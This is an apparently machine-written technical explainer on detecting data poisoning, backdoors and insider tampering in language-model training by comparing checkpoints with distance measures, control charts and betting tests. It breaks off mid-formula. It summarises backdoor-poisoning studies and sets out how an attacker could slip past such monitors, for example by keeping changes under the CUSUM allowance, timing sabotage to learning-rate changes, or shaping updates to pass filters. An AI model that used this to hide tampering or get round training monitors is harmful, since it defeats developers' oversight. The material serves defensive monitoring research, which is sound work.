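# Monitoring training checkpoints for sabotage and data poisoning

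## What checkpoint monitoring is and what it is meant to catch

Checkpoint monitoring means comparing successive saved copies of a machine-learning model, called checkpoints, during training and raising an alarm when two neighbouring copies differ more than expected. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume a run after a hardware failure or go back a little when something goes wrong. Comparing checkpoints might also improve security by revealing, before release, that an outsider has planted harmful examples in the training data, that an employee has altered the model, or that the model has acquired an ability nobody planned for. Whether this works depends largely on how much checkpoints differ in a run with none of these problems.

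### How training works

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The formula's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine these probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a process in which algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes.

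The adjusting happens in steps. For each step the training program takes a batch of text and computes the loss, which is high where the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer moves the weights the other way. In the simplest version,

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

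where θ is the full list of weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which controls how far one step goes. A weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.78.

The learning rate follows a schedule during training. In *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, the developers raised the rate steadily over the first 6,000 steps (the warmup), kept it at 0.0025 for another 40,000, cut it to 0.0005 when progress slowed, and lowered it to zero over the last tenth of training.

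*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows how many checkpoints a large training run can produce. The team's largest model has about 375 billion weights, and the first and longest stage of its training ran for 450,000 steps, with about 34 million tokens per batch. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 during that stage, with more than 8 billion tokens of training text between consecutive checkpoints. They deleted older checkpoints as they went and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps, which left about 90. They also saved the optimizer's internal state, because a run cannot properly resume without it. Researchers who study checkpoints mostly use *Pythia* (2023), an older suite of smaller open models with 154 checkpoints each, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

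Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text of every kind. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, such as helpful answers. It is one of several methods that developers collectively call post-training.

Modern training commonly limits how far a strange batch can move the model, which makes it harder to spot bad data by looking for unusually long steps. The K2 Team, for example, used AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, and also scaled down any gradient whose overall length exceeded 1.0. With both measures, the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the text in the batch.

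### Poisoned data, tampering and unplanned change

Data poisoning is putting examples into the training data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example. The researchers continued training a half-trained Pythia model, with some poisoned batches, until it switched from English to German whenever the trigger appeared. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, in this case continuing in German. They also measured how often the model kept to English when there was no trigger, and when the input contained a string that only resembled the trigger.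 The backdoor lowered neither of these two figures, so a tester using ordinary English prompts would not notice it.

Whether poisoning shows up as a jump between checkpoints depends on how the poisoned data is distributed through training. A burst of poisoned batches or a poisoned fine-tuning set leaves earlier, unaffected checkpoints for comparison, but poison spread thinly through the whole corpus does not. In their main experiments, which used a different backdoor, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through all of the training data, and 250 of them were enough to implant it. Availability poisoning, which degrades a model across the board, is easier to notice than a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes that the usual performance metrics will generally reveal it.

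An insider with access could deliberately edit the weights, replace the whole file, change the training code or poison a private fine-tuning set. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in the policy report *AI Integrity*, rate direct edits as fairly easy to catch, because adding random noise to the weights makes the loss rise sharply against the logged curve, and setting weights to zero leaves the zeros behind. This argument is persuasive for vandalism, but less so for a small, careful edit by an insider who wants the model to keep working. If the whole file is replaced, a model trained separately from scratch would lie very far from the last checkpoint, but one fine-tuned from that checkpoint for a few hundred steps might be no further away than the next untampered checkpoint. For detecting swaps, Banerjee and Aarne prefer signed checkpoints and checksums to any measure of distance.

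An insider may also know about the monitoring and plan around it. A similar problem exists in federated learning, where many clients each train on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. The server can filter out suspicious updates, but NIST warns that motivated attackers get past these filters by adding the filter's limits as a constraint when they compute the malicious update.

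The last target is change that no attacker caused. Between two checkpoints, a model may become much better at something dangerous or start behaving differently. A jump in a test score can come from smooth underlying change. Suppose a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If the model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%, though the weights and token probabilities may have changed no faster than in any other week. An alarm based on the distance between checkpoints could therefore miss the change a safety team most wants to detect.

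### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on are saved at equal intervals, and dₜ is the distance between θₜ₋₁ and θₜ. A monitor consists of a choice of distance and a rule for raising an alarm based on the sequence d₂, d₃, d₄, …. The rule may be a fixed upper limit, or it may add up small deviations until together they justify an alarm. The distance has to be chosen before the rule, and distances fall into two families.

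Weight-space distance compares the numbers in the files. The usual form is the norm of the difference,

dₜ = ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Take a model with only two weights and three checkpoints: (1.0, 2.0), then (1.3, 2.4), then (1.7, 2.1). The first change is (0.3, 0.4), with norm √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The second is (0.4, −0.3), and its norm is 0.5 as well. A chart of dₜ would be perfectly flat.

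Yet the model has turned a corner. The angle φ between successive updates picks this up:

cos φ = (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂) / (dₜ dₜ₋₁)

In the example the top line is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees. Ordinary training can produce an angle this wide. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) tracked both measures while training an ordinary image classifier, saving a checkpoint after each pass through the data. The angle between successive updates went above 90 degrees quite early and stayed there. Momentum, a standard optimizer setting that carries part of each step into the next, made the angle wider.

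A monitor can also compute the norm separately for each layer, which is one of the blocks of weights that the input passes through in turn. This makes a change in a single layer easier to notice. In a model with 100 layers that each normally move by 1, the overall norm is 10. If one layer moves by 3 instead, the overall norm rises only to 10.4, while that layer's own norm triples. However, this method requires 100 charts instead of one, and each can produce false alarms.

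Function-space distance ignores the weights and compares what the two checkpoints do with the same inputs. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probability distributions p and q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

summed over the possible outcomes x. If the old checkpoint gives two candidate words a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.667), or about 0.21 bits. If the words are four bytes long, that is about 0.05 bits per byte of text.

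Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice one estimates. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, use 10,000 fixed passages averaging 972 bytes. They record the logarithm of the probability that each model assigns to each passage. For a pair of checkpoints their method comes down to taking the change δ in that logarithm for every passage and halving its variance:

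KL ≈ (1/2N) Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where N is the number of passages and δ̄ the average change. Say there are four passages of 1,000 bytes, and the natural logarithms rise by 10, 30, 10 and 30. The average is 20, every passage lies 10 away from it, and the variance is 100. Half of that is 50 in natural units, or 72 bits per passage, which is 0.072 bits per byte. Kishino and colleagues typically found between 0.05 and 0.1 for Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart early in training, once warmup was over. Note that the average drops out of the formula. A checkpoint that improved on every passage by exactly the same amount would register no distance at all.

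The two families can disagree completely. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. The opposite failure is worse for a defender. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour alone adds almost nothing to function-space distance unless the fixed texts happen to contain the trigger, which the defender does not know. Even if a text does contain the trigger, data cleaning can remove it. Kishino and colleagues removed passages whose probabilities varied irregularly from checkpoint to checkpoint, which is sensible for a study of ordinary training but would defeat the purpose of a monitor.

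### What a proposal has to establish

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical checks on weight updates for deployed models that continue to receive them. They treat abrupt changes in the weight distribution, "unusually large" norms and shifts confined to a few parameters as possible signs of a backdoor. Their paper does not cover attacks during training, and it gives no threshold for "unusually large". *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that a scientist trained a model honestly, applies the idea to training itself. Its snapshots record the norm of the weight change since the previous batch, the gradient norms of individual layers and about a dozen other statistics.

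A limit on such a number is of little use until somebody has measured how far an attack moves it. Early figures suggest a modest effect. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call software tools, poisoned fine-tuning changed the distribution of the weights 1.25 to 1.95 times as much as clean fine-tuning did over nearly the same number of steps. The study measured each change from the starting model and had a clean run for comparison. Someone monitoring a single run has no clean run to compare it with, so the difference would be harder to detect.

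Checkpoints also vary in runs where nothing is wrong. When the *MiniLingua* developers cut their learning rate to a fifth, the distance between checkpoints should have shrunk by roughly the same factor, a far bigger change than the one in *SilentCall*. Their loss later dropped sharply because they had switched to better data. The K2 Team changed the data mixture of its largest model partway through training and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. It then began the next stage from an average of four checkpoints, which changed the weights without a training step. A developer knows about such events in advance and can discount them, but an insider who knows the schedule could also time sabotage to coincide with them.

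To set a baseline, *SciCheck* has the verifier train a second model to the same plan and derives the tolerance from that run. This is reasonable for a small experiment but would double the cost of a large one. Smaller models might serve as the reference instead. The K2 Team trained four models of very different sizes with their settings scaled together, and the normalized loss curves were nearly identical. However, that result may not carry over to distances between checkpoints. The four models also shared one corpus, so a poisoned document in it would have gone into both the reference runs and the monitored run.

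## Control charts, change-point tests and their false alarms

Even with a trustworthy baseline, a team has to decide how far a distance may stray from it before they stop to investigate. Manufacturers have faced the same decision for a century. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces the control chart to Walter Shewhart's 1924 work for an AT&T production plant. Shewhart separated the variation that any process shows when nothing is wrong from variation with a specific cause that someone can find and remove. His chart plots a measurement over time between two limits, and an engineer looks for a cause only when a point falls outside them.

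Charting starts with a calibration phase, called Phase I. The engineer collects measurements while the process seems sound, checks that they are stable, and uses their mean μ and standard deviation σ to set the limits. In the monitoring phase, called Phase II, any new measurement xₜ outside the limits raises an alarm. For a training run, xₜ would be the checkpoint distance dₜ.

### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

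A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when xₜ lies more than 3σ from μ. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them trigger a false alarm when nothing is wrong, according to lecture notes from Auburn University. The chart uses only the latest value, so it is poor at detecting a small shift that lasts. The open textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates this with 15 random values whose standard deviation is 5. The first seven come from a process with a mean of 50, and the other eight from one with a mean of about 56.5. None of the 15 values crosses the limits of 35 and 65, although all of the last eight lie above 50.

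CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

with an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k is subtracted at every step, so ordinary scatter tends to pull the sum back to zero, and the max stops it from going below. Common settings are k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ or 5σ. In units of σ, the textbook's sum stands at 0.14 after the seventh value. The eighth value is 1.95 above the mean, which brings the sum to 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. It then climbs to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, and so passes h = 5 at the twelfth value, the fifth after the shift. With h = 4 the alarm would have come two values sooner. This version notices only increases; a second sum, with the signs reversed, notices decreases.

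The choice of k comes from a comparison of two hypotheses. Measure x from the old mean in units of σ, and ask how much more probable it would be if the mean had risen by δ. The logarithm of that ratio is

δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

With k = δ/2, each step of the CUSUM adds the evidence for a shift of size δ, up to a constant factor. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, notes that no other chart with the same false alarm rate detects a shift of that size sooner on average. An attacker who knows k can keep the sum from tending to grow by making sure that tampering lengthens each distance by less than k on average.

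EWMA, the exponentially weighted moving average, smooths the measurements:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

starting from z₀ = μ. With λ = 0.2 the latest value has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. An average varies less than single values do, so its limits can be narrower. They settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which for λ = 0.2 and the textbook's L = 2.938 is μ ± 0.98σ. On the same 15 values the EWMA reaches 55.1 at the tenth, just over its limit of 54.9 and two values ahead of the CUSUM with h = 5.

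Which chart is better for checkpoints depends on the attack. A single edit to the weights lengthens one distance, and the next distances are normal again. A Shewhart chart has only one chance to catch that spike, and the probability is one half if the spike averages 3σ. A CUSUM at zero with h = 5 would need a spike of more than 5.5σ to signal. Poisoned batches that continue from some point onward could lengthen every later distance, which suits the CUSUM. None of these charts can detect poison that has been present since the first step. Engineers often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side, which covers both spikes and lasting shifts but produces false alarms from both charts.

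### Searching a finished series

These charts work forward, one value at a time. After an alarm, or once training has ended, an investigator has the whole series and can search it for the point where it changed. The standard method tries every split of the n values into the first m and the rest, and gives each split the score

(m(n − m)/n) × (mean before − mean after)²

The highest score marks the most likely place for a change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to vectors in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, using the squared length of the difference between the two mean vectors. The formula could therefore handle a list of distances, one for each layer.

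On the textbook's 15 values, the search gives the best score, 224, to the split after the first value, which happened to be unusually low. The true split, after the seventh value, comes second with 193, but would come first if each side had to contain at least two values. The winning score also needs a higher threshold than the score for a split chosen in advance, because it is the best of 14 tries. One way to set that threshold is to shuffle the values many times and record how high the best score gets by chance, but this is valid only if the order of honest values carries no information.

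Developers need to know when a change happened almost as much as whether it happened, because the date determines which checkpoint is safe to restore. The CUSUM gives only a rough date. In the example, its sum was last zero after the first value, so dating the change from that point would place it six values too early. This error is harmless if the team only loses some good training, but dating the change too late would leave the team restarting from a poisoned checkpoint.

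### False alarms in a run with 133 distances

The open Pythia models are an example of a realistic run length. Each has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 143,000, which makes 134 checkpoints and 133 successive distances. Assuming for now that the distances in an honest run are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance that a three-sigma chart raises no alarm during the run is 0.9973 to the power of 133, or 70%. So about 30% of honest runs would raise at least one false alarm.

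The number of false alarms grows with the number of charts. A developer who charts 100 weight matrices separately has 13,300 points and should expect about 36 false alarms per run. Saving checkpoints more often also adds false alarms. The K2 Team saved about 1,800 checkpoints in its first training stage, which would produce about five false alarms on a single chart.

Widening the limits reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to catch. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run at 1%, a single chart of 133 points needs limits near four sigma, and 100 such charts need limits near five. Five-sigma limits have less than a 3% chance of catching a one-off spike averaging 3σ, and they take about 40 checkpoints on average to catch a lasting shift of the same size, which three-sigma limits would catch in about two. SPC for Excel's *Three Sigma Limits and Control Charts* criticizes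 treating a chart as a series of hypothesis tests and widening its limits as the points add up. That criticism has some force in a factory, where an engineer can often check a machine quickly. A training team has more reason to count false alarms over the whole run if investigating one means halting thousands of processors or rerunning part of the training.

Statisticians usually compare charts by average run length, the mean number of measurements before an alarm. It should be high when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and low after a change, when it measures the delay in detection. With no change, the three-sigma chart has an average run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370, although half of all such charts give their first false alarm within about 256 measurements. The table compares run lengths for CUSUM and two-sided Shewhart charts. The CUSUM figures are for upward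 shifts with k = 0.5σ and come from SAS, a maker of statistical software. The Shewhart figures come from JMP, another statistics program, and the textbook chapter.

| Lasting shift | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, h = 4σ | CUSUM, h = 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 335 | 931 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 77 | 142 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A two-sided CUSUM detects decreases as well as increases. Its no-change run length is 168 for h = 4σ and 465 for h = 5σ, about half that of a one-sided CUSUM, and its delays for shifts of 0.5σ or more are almost the same. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 performs almost exactly like the two-sided CUSUM with h = 5σ.

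Over 133 distances, a no-change run length of 335 means that roughly a third of honest runs raise a false alarm, and one of 931 means that about 13% do. The CUSUM with h = 5σ is therefore clearly better than the three-sigma chart for small lasting shifts, with fewer false alarms and a quarter of the delay at 1σ. That delay is still ten checkpoints, or 10,000 training steps, while the model keeps learning from whatever caused the shift. At 0.5σ the delay is 38,000 steps, more than a quarter of the monitored stretch, and at 0.25σ it is 142,000 steps, which is longer than the run.

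When a training run stops and restarts, an insider has a good opportunity to swap a file. For restarts, the textbook describes a modification by the statisticians Lucas and Crosier, who start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5σ, this shortens the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, and lowers the average run length before a false alarm only from 465 measurements to 430.

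All of this is in units of σ, so an attack's size in sigmas depends on how much honest distances vary. The weakest effect in *SilentCall* was a change 25% larger than that of clean fine-tuning. That increase is five sigma, and easy to see, if the standard deviation of honest distances is 5% of their mean, but only one sigma if it is 25%.

### How many flagged runs are sabotaged

Suppose one training run in 1,000 is sabotaged, and the monitor flags 80% of sabotaged runs and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it would flag 80 of the 100 sabotaged runs and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 1.6% of flagged runs would be sabotaged. If it flagged 30% of honest runs, as the three-sigma chart does, that share would drop to about one in 380. For half of all flagged runs to be sabotaged, the monitor could flag no more than 0.08% of honest runs.

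The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the true rate of sabotage, which nobody knows. For a developer that is a known target, with one run in 20 sabotaged, the same monitor would be right about 46% of the time. Even when only 1.6% of alarms are correct, an alarm can be worth having if the next check takes little effort, because it raises the odds of sabotage sixteenfold. Requiring both this test and a second one with the same error rates to raise an alarm would increase the share to about 20%, provided that their mistakes were independent, but the two tests together would catch only 64% of the sabotage. Two distances computed from the same pair of checkpoints would not be independent, because a strange but harmless batch of data that makes one of them jump may well do the same to the other.

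False alarms waste time. A team that has investigated 60 of them without finding anything will also probably investigate the next alarm less carefully, and an insider on the team will know that.

### Where checkpoints break the textbook assumptions

The figures so far assume that honest distances behave like independent draws from one fixed normal distribution. Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, observe that values in real series are rarely even independent and drawn from a single distribution. Checkpoints violate this assumption in several ways.

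The distances between checkpoints follow the learning-rate schedule, so they have no fixed mean. Suppose the typical distance falls steadily from 1.2 to 0.8 over the run, with a scatter of 0.05 around the trend. A chart centred on 1.0 with limits at 0.85 and 1.15 would raise alarms at both ends of an honest run. If the developer instead computes the standard deviation from all the distances, the trend raises it to about 0.126 and the upper limit to 1.38. A jump of 0.2 in the middle of the run, four times the true scatter, would then pass without an alarm. A trend can also stay within the limits. NIST's engineering handbook gives the example of 30 points within limits, of which the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last five below, and says that something is still wrong with such a process, but that pattern would be normal for a training run with a falling learning rate.

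Neighbouring distances also share a checkpoint, so if one checkpoint lands unusually far off the general path, the distances to and from it are both long. In a simple model where each squared distance is the sum of two independent contributions, one from each end, neighbouring squared distances have a correlation of 0.5. A CUSUM is sensitive to this correlation because it adds neighbouring values, and sums of many such values have twice the variance they would have if the values were independent. By a standard approximation, that cuts the no-change run length of the CUSUM with h = 5σ from 931 to something like 100, so most untampered runs of 133 distances would raise an alarm.

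Extreme values are a problem mainly for charts with wide limits. A burst of odd text or a brief instability in training can produce a distance far outside the usual range, and a normal distribution underestimates how often this happens. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative, puts 1.4% of values beyond three sigma when scaled to the same σ, about five times as many as the normal distribution. It puts 0.32% beyond five sigma, more than 5,000 times as many. Under this distribution, the 100 charts with five-sigma limits would produce about 43 false alarms per run instead of almost none. Setting limits that wide requires an assumption about how often rare values occur, and 133 measurements from an untampered run are too few to test it.

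There may also be only one run to learn from. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting up a chart. In a Pythia-sized run, calibration would use most of the 133 distances and leave only 8 to 33 to monitor. A shorter calibration gives a less reliable estimate of σ. Even with the 25 small groups of measurements that manuals recommend, one estimate in ten falls more than 10% below the true σ, according to the textbook chapter. If the estimate is 10% too low, the intended three-sigma limits are actually at 2.7 times the true σ, and the share of honest runs with a false alarm doubles from 30% to 60%.

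### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to handle a trend is to remove it. Factories that make a few items of one product and then switch to another do something similar. They subtract each product's target from the measurement, divide by that product's standard deviation, and plot everything on one chart. A developer could divide each distance by the learning rate, or subtract a smooth curve fitted to the series. Subtracting a fitted curve can also remove evidence of an attack, because a poisoning effect that builds up slowly looks just like a trend. The learning rate is a known setting, so dividing by it avoids this problem unless the attacker can change it.

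*Summer-22B* (2026), a report on training a video model, takes the expected values from theory instead. Its developers recorded gradient sizes, weight norms and update sizes for every layer at each validation checkpoint. They compared these with the range predicted by μP, a set of rules for scaling a network's settings with its size, and treated a departure from the range as an early sign of unstable training. This method needs no calibration run, but it does need exceptions, because some of the model's parameters leave the range even in healthy training. A range wide enough to include every healthy run would probably also include the effects of a modest attack.

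The crudest fix for correlated measurements is to keep only one in every ten, which multiplies the reaction time by ten and would leave a Pythia run with 13 distances. Residual charts use all the measurements. They forecast each value from the earlier ones, often with an EWMA, and plot the difference between forecast and measurement. If the forecasting model is right, these differences are independent and an ordinary chart works again. But the forecast soon adapts to an attack. After a lasting shift of 1σ, an EWMA forecast with λ = 0.2 is off by 1σ, then 0.8σ, then 0.64σ, then 0.51σ. A CUSUM with an allowance of k = 0.5σ accumulates less than 1σ before the errors drop below k, far short of a threshold h of 4σ or 5σ. A residual chart therefore loses much of the sensitivity to lasting shifts that is the reason to choose a CUSUM.

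A multivariate chart can replace the 100 separate ones. The best known, Hotelling's T², computes

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is now the list of all 100 distances at one checkpoint, μ their means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how each distance varies and how it moves together with every other. There is one statistic and one limit. But Σ has 5,050 separate entries to estimate, and with fewer than 101 calibration measurements it has no inverse, so T² does not exist. Chang and Ghafariasl mention two ways out, which are to assume that the covariances have a simple structure or to compress the data first. Either may throw away the direction in which an attack would show.

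The combined statistic also changes which attacks are visible. Suppose Σ is known, the 100 distances are independent of each other, and the false-alarm rate for the whole run is 1%. The limit for T² is then about 163, against an average of 100 for clean checkpoints. If every matrix shifts by 1σ, T² rises to about 200 and an alarm is nearly certain, while 100 separate charts with five-sigma limits would almost never raise one. T² is worse at detecting an insider who edits one layer, because a single changed matrix has to move by nearly 8σ for an even chance of an alarm, compared with 5σ on its own chart. More elaborate detectors are not reliably better than these methods. Audibert and colleagues compared 16 methods, from multivariate versions of CUSUM and EWMA to deep neural networks, on five real datasets, and no family of methods beat the others.

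A newer approach treats monitoring as gambling. Before each measurement arrives, an imaginary bettor stakes part of their money on a guess about how the data has changed. The rules are fair, so that if nothing has changed the bettor cannot expect to make a profit, however cleverly they adapt their bets. In the version by Zhou and colleagues the bettor chooses a score f and a betting fraction λ, and each bet multiplies their wealth by 1 + λr, where

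r = f(new measurement) − average of f on honest measurements

If the bettor starts with one unit, their expected wealth in an honest run never exceeds one, no matter when they stop. The chance that their wealth ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, because otherwise a bettor who stopped on reaching 100 would have an expected wealth above one. The developer can check the result after every checkpoint and stop monitoring at any time without weakening this guarantee.

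A bettor who begins at the first checkpoint and bets on a change that comes at the eightieth will have lost nearly everything by then. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an e-detector, which hands the bettor a new unit at every step:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

The bettor receives one unit per step, so in an honest run the expected total M is at most the number of steps. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1,000, the average run length without a change (the average number of steps before a false alarm) is therefore at least 1,000.

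This limits how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of one during a particular run. To hold that chance to 1%, a developer could divide a single unit into 133 stakes and release one at each checkpoint. A single stake would have to grow 13,300-fold to bring the total to 100. With normal data and a shift of 1σ, the best possible bet typically multiplies the money by 1.65 per checkpoint, so the alarm takes about 19 checkpoints. A CUSUM needs about 16 if h is raised to give the same 1% chance of a false alarm. The three extra checkpoints seem acceptable, because a betting test can also work without assuming a normal distribution. Zhou and colleagues require f to stay within fixed bounds and cap the betting fraction, so one extreme measurement cannot trigger the alarm. Those bounds would add some delay.

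The guarantee still depends on knowing the honest average of f, which Zhou and colleagues estimate from a calibration set. In their tests, 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms near the intended rate. Their proof covers independent observations. A falling learning rate would make the game unfair, just as it moves the centre line of a Shewhart chart, so a developer would still have to remove the trend first. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, stresses that guarantees for language models must hold when observations are dependent and when the test is checked repeatedly. So far, betting tests handle repeated checking better than dependence.

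### Control charts on neural networks so far

Most work that applies control charts to neural networks monitors models that have finished training, usually to check whether their inputs still resemble the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinic that feeds 100 CT images a day into a model for 60 days. Halfway through, they increased the share of images taken at the wrong angle from 0–1% to 3–5%. A CUSUM of the daily averages raised an alarm two days later. The three-sigma chart gave a single alarm on day 37 and then returned to normal, so an operator might have dismissed it. In a similar test with chest x-rays, the CUSUM raised an alarm after one day, while the points on the three-sigma chart approached the limit without crossing it. When the researchers mixed children's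 x-rays into a stream of adult ones, the CUSUM reacted quickly but had given several false alarms before the change.

These results support the theory that a CUSUM does best when a shift is small and lasting. However, the conditions were easier than in training, because the simulated days were all alike before the change and the researchers had plenty of normal images for setting the limits.

*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) shows how badly calibration can go wrong. The researchers trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and charted its embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes from an image just before its final answer. They set their charts to flag 5% of normal images, and the charts flagged 5% of the calibration images but between 30% and 54% of new, ordinary test images. This is partly because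 the classifier gets about a tenth of the test images wrong, and the charts flagged around nine in ten of those. But the charts also flagged at least a quarter of the images it classified correctly.

The reference images probably explain much of the rest. For each kind of object, Malinovskaya and colleagues had picked the training images the network was most confident about, so the reference set was cleaner than the images the charts were later used on. Enlarging it from 2,000 to 4,000 images per class lowered the false-alarm rate from about 50% to just over 30%, but also lowered the share of foreign images that the charts caught from about 90% to between 73% and 83%. A developer who calibrates on a quiet stretch of training, or on the smoothest of several earlier runs, risks the same mistake.

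Zhou and colleagues tested their betting method on streams of text and images, including clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a hospital before and after a known model update. Bettors that learned what to look for detected the changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and the fastest bettor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. That flexibility would be useful against sabotage, whose form nobody knows beforehand, but the bettor can only learn from differences that the measurements contain.

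Researchers already monitor models during training, mostly to keep the training stable, and have applied CUSUM to a language model's grammar. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) describes a controller that checks every update the optimizer proposes. It measures how the update affects something that training does not directly optimize, such as the loss on a separate set of examples, and compares this with what stable training would produce. If the difference is too large, the controller rejects the update and returns to the last accepted state. This might stop crude sabotage, but probably not a backdoor.

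*BaFFLe* (2020), a defence for federated learning, is an early exception that does look for poisoning. After every round, some clients check the updated shared model's predictions and report whether its behaviour has become suspicious. The method relies on the model having stabilised, because early in training it changes sharply from round to round. This leaves early training unprotected, which the designers accept because backdoors planted then tended to disappear within one round. They also found that the defence worked when it started late, even if attackers had already tried to poison the model.

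## How far checkpoints move in ordinary training

The reliability of control limits depends on the measurements of ordinary training used to set them. Kishino and colleagues provide such measurements for five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights.

### Distances between Pythia checkpoints

Each checkpoint's log-probabilities for the 10,000 fixed passages form a log-likelihood vector, a point in 10,000-dimensional space. Kishino and colleagues centre these points by subtracting each checkpoint's average and each passage's average. The squared distance between two centred points, divided by twice the number of passages, is the halved variance used earlier to estimate KL divergence.

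Half the variance equals the KL divergence if passages are drawn from the old checkpoint and δ, the change in the natural logarithm of a passage's probability, is normally distributed with mean m and variance s². The ratio of new to old probability, e^δ, averages 1 because the new probabilities add up to 1. For a normally distributed δ, that average is also e^(m + s²/2), so m must be −s²/2. The KL divergence is the average of −δ, which is therefore s²/2. This is only approximate for real passages, because they come from the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia trained, and not from the checkpoint.

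Distances are largest during warmup, the first 1,430 steps, when the learning rate is rising and neighbouring checkpoints mostly differ by more than 10 bits per byte. After warmup, the distance over 1,000 steps is typically 0.05 to 0.1 early in training and falls to between 0.01 and 0.05 late in the run. In the 410M model, the distance is 0.069 from step 10,000 to 11,000, 0.053 from step 50,000 to 51,000, and 0.023 from step 100,000 to 101,000.

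Two 410M models trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, end up about 0.12 apart. Fine-tuning moves a model by a median of 0.40. Storing the weights in 8-bit numbers to save memory moves it by 0.44, about 40 times the median distance between late checkpoints. A monitor must therefore compare checkpoints in the same number format.

An alarm limit has to account for how much the distances vary as well as their average. Over the last 50,000 steps the distances have a mean of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.005, or 36% of the mean. A limit set three standard deviations above the mean would be 0.029, about twice the mean. Over the first 50,000 steps the standard deviation is 60% of the mean. These figures include the downward trend and seem to pool the five models, so a chart for one model with the trend removed could have tighter limits.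 Sampling error is small, at less than 2% of each distance in the 410M model. For a model of about 7 billion weights, scoring the passages took only about ten minutes per checkpoint on one graphics processor (GPU).

### Drift in weights and in outputs

Kishino and colleagues also measured how distance builds up over longer stretches. They fitted the power law

squared distance ∝ (t − t₀)^c

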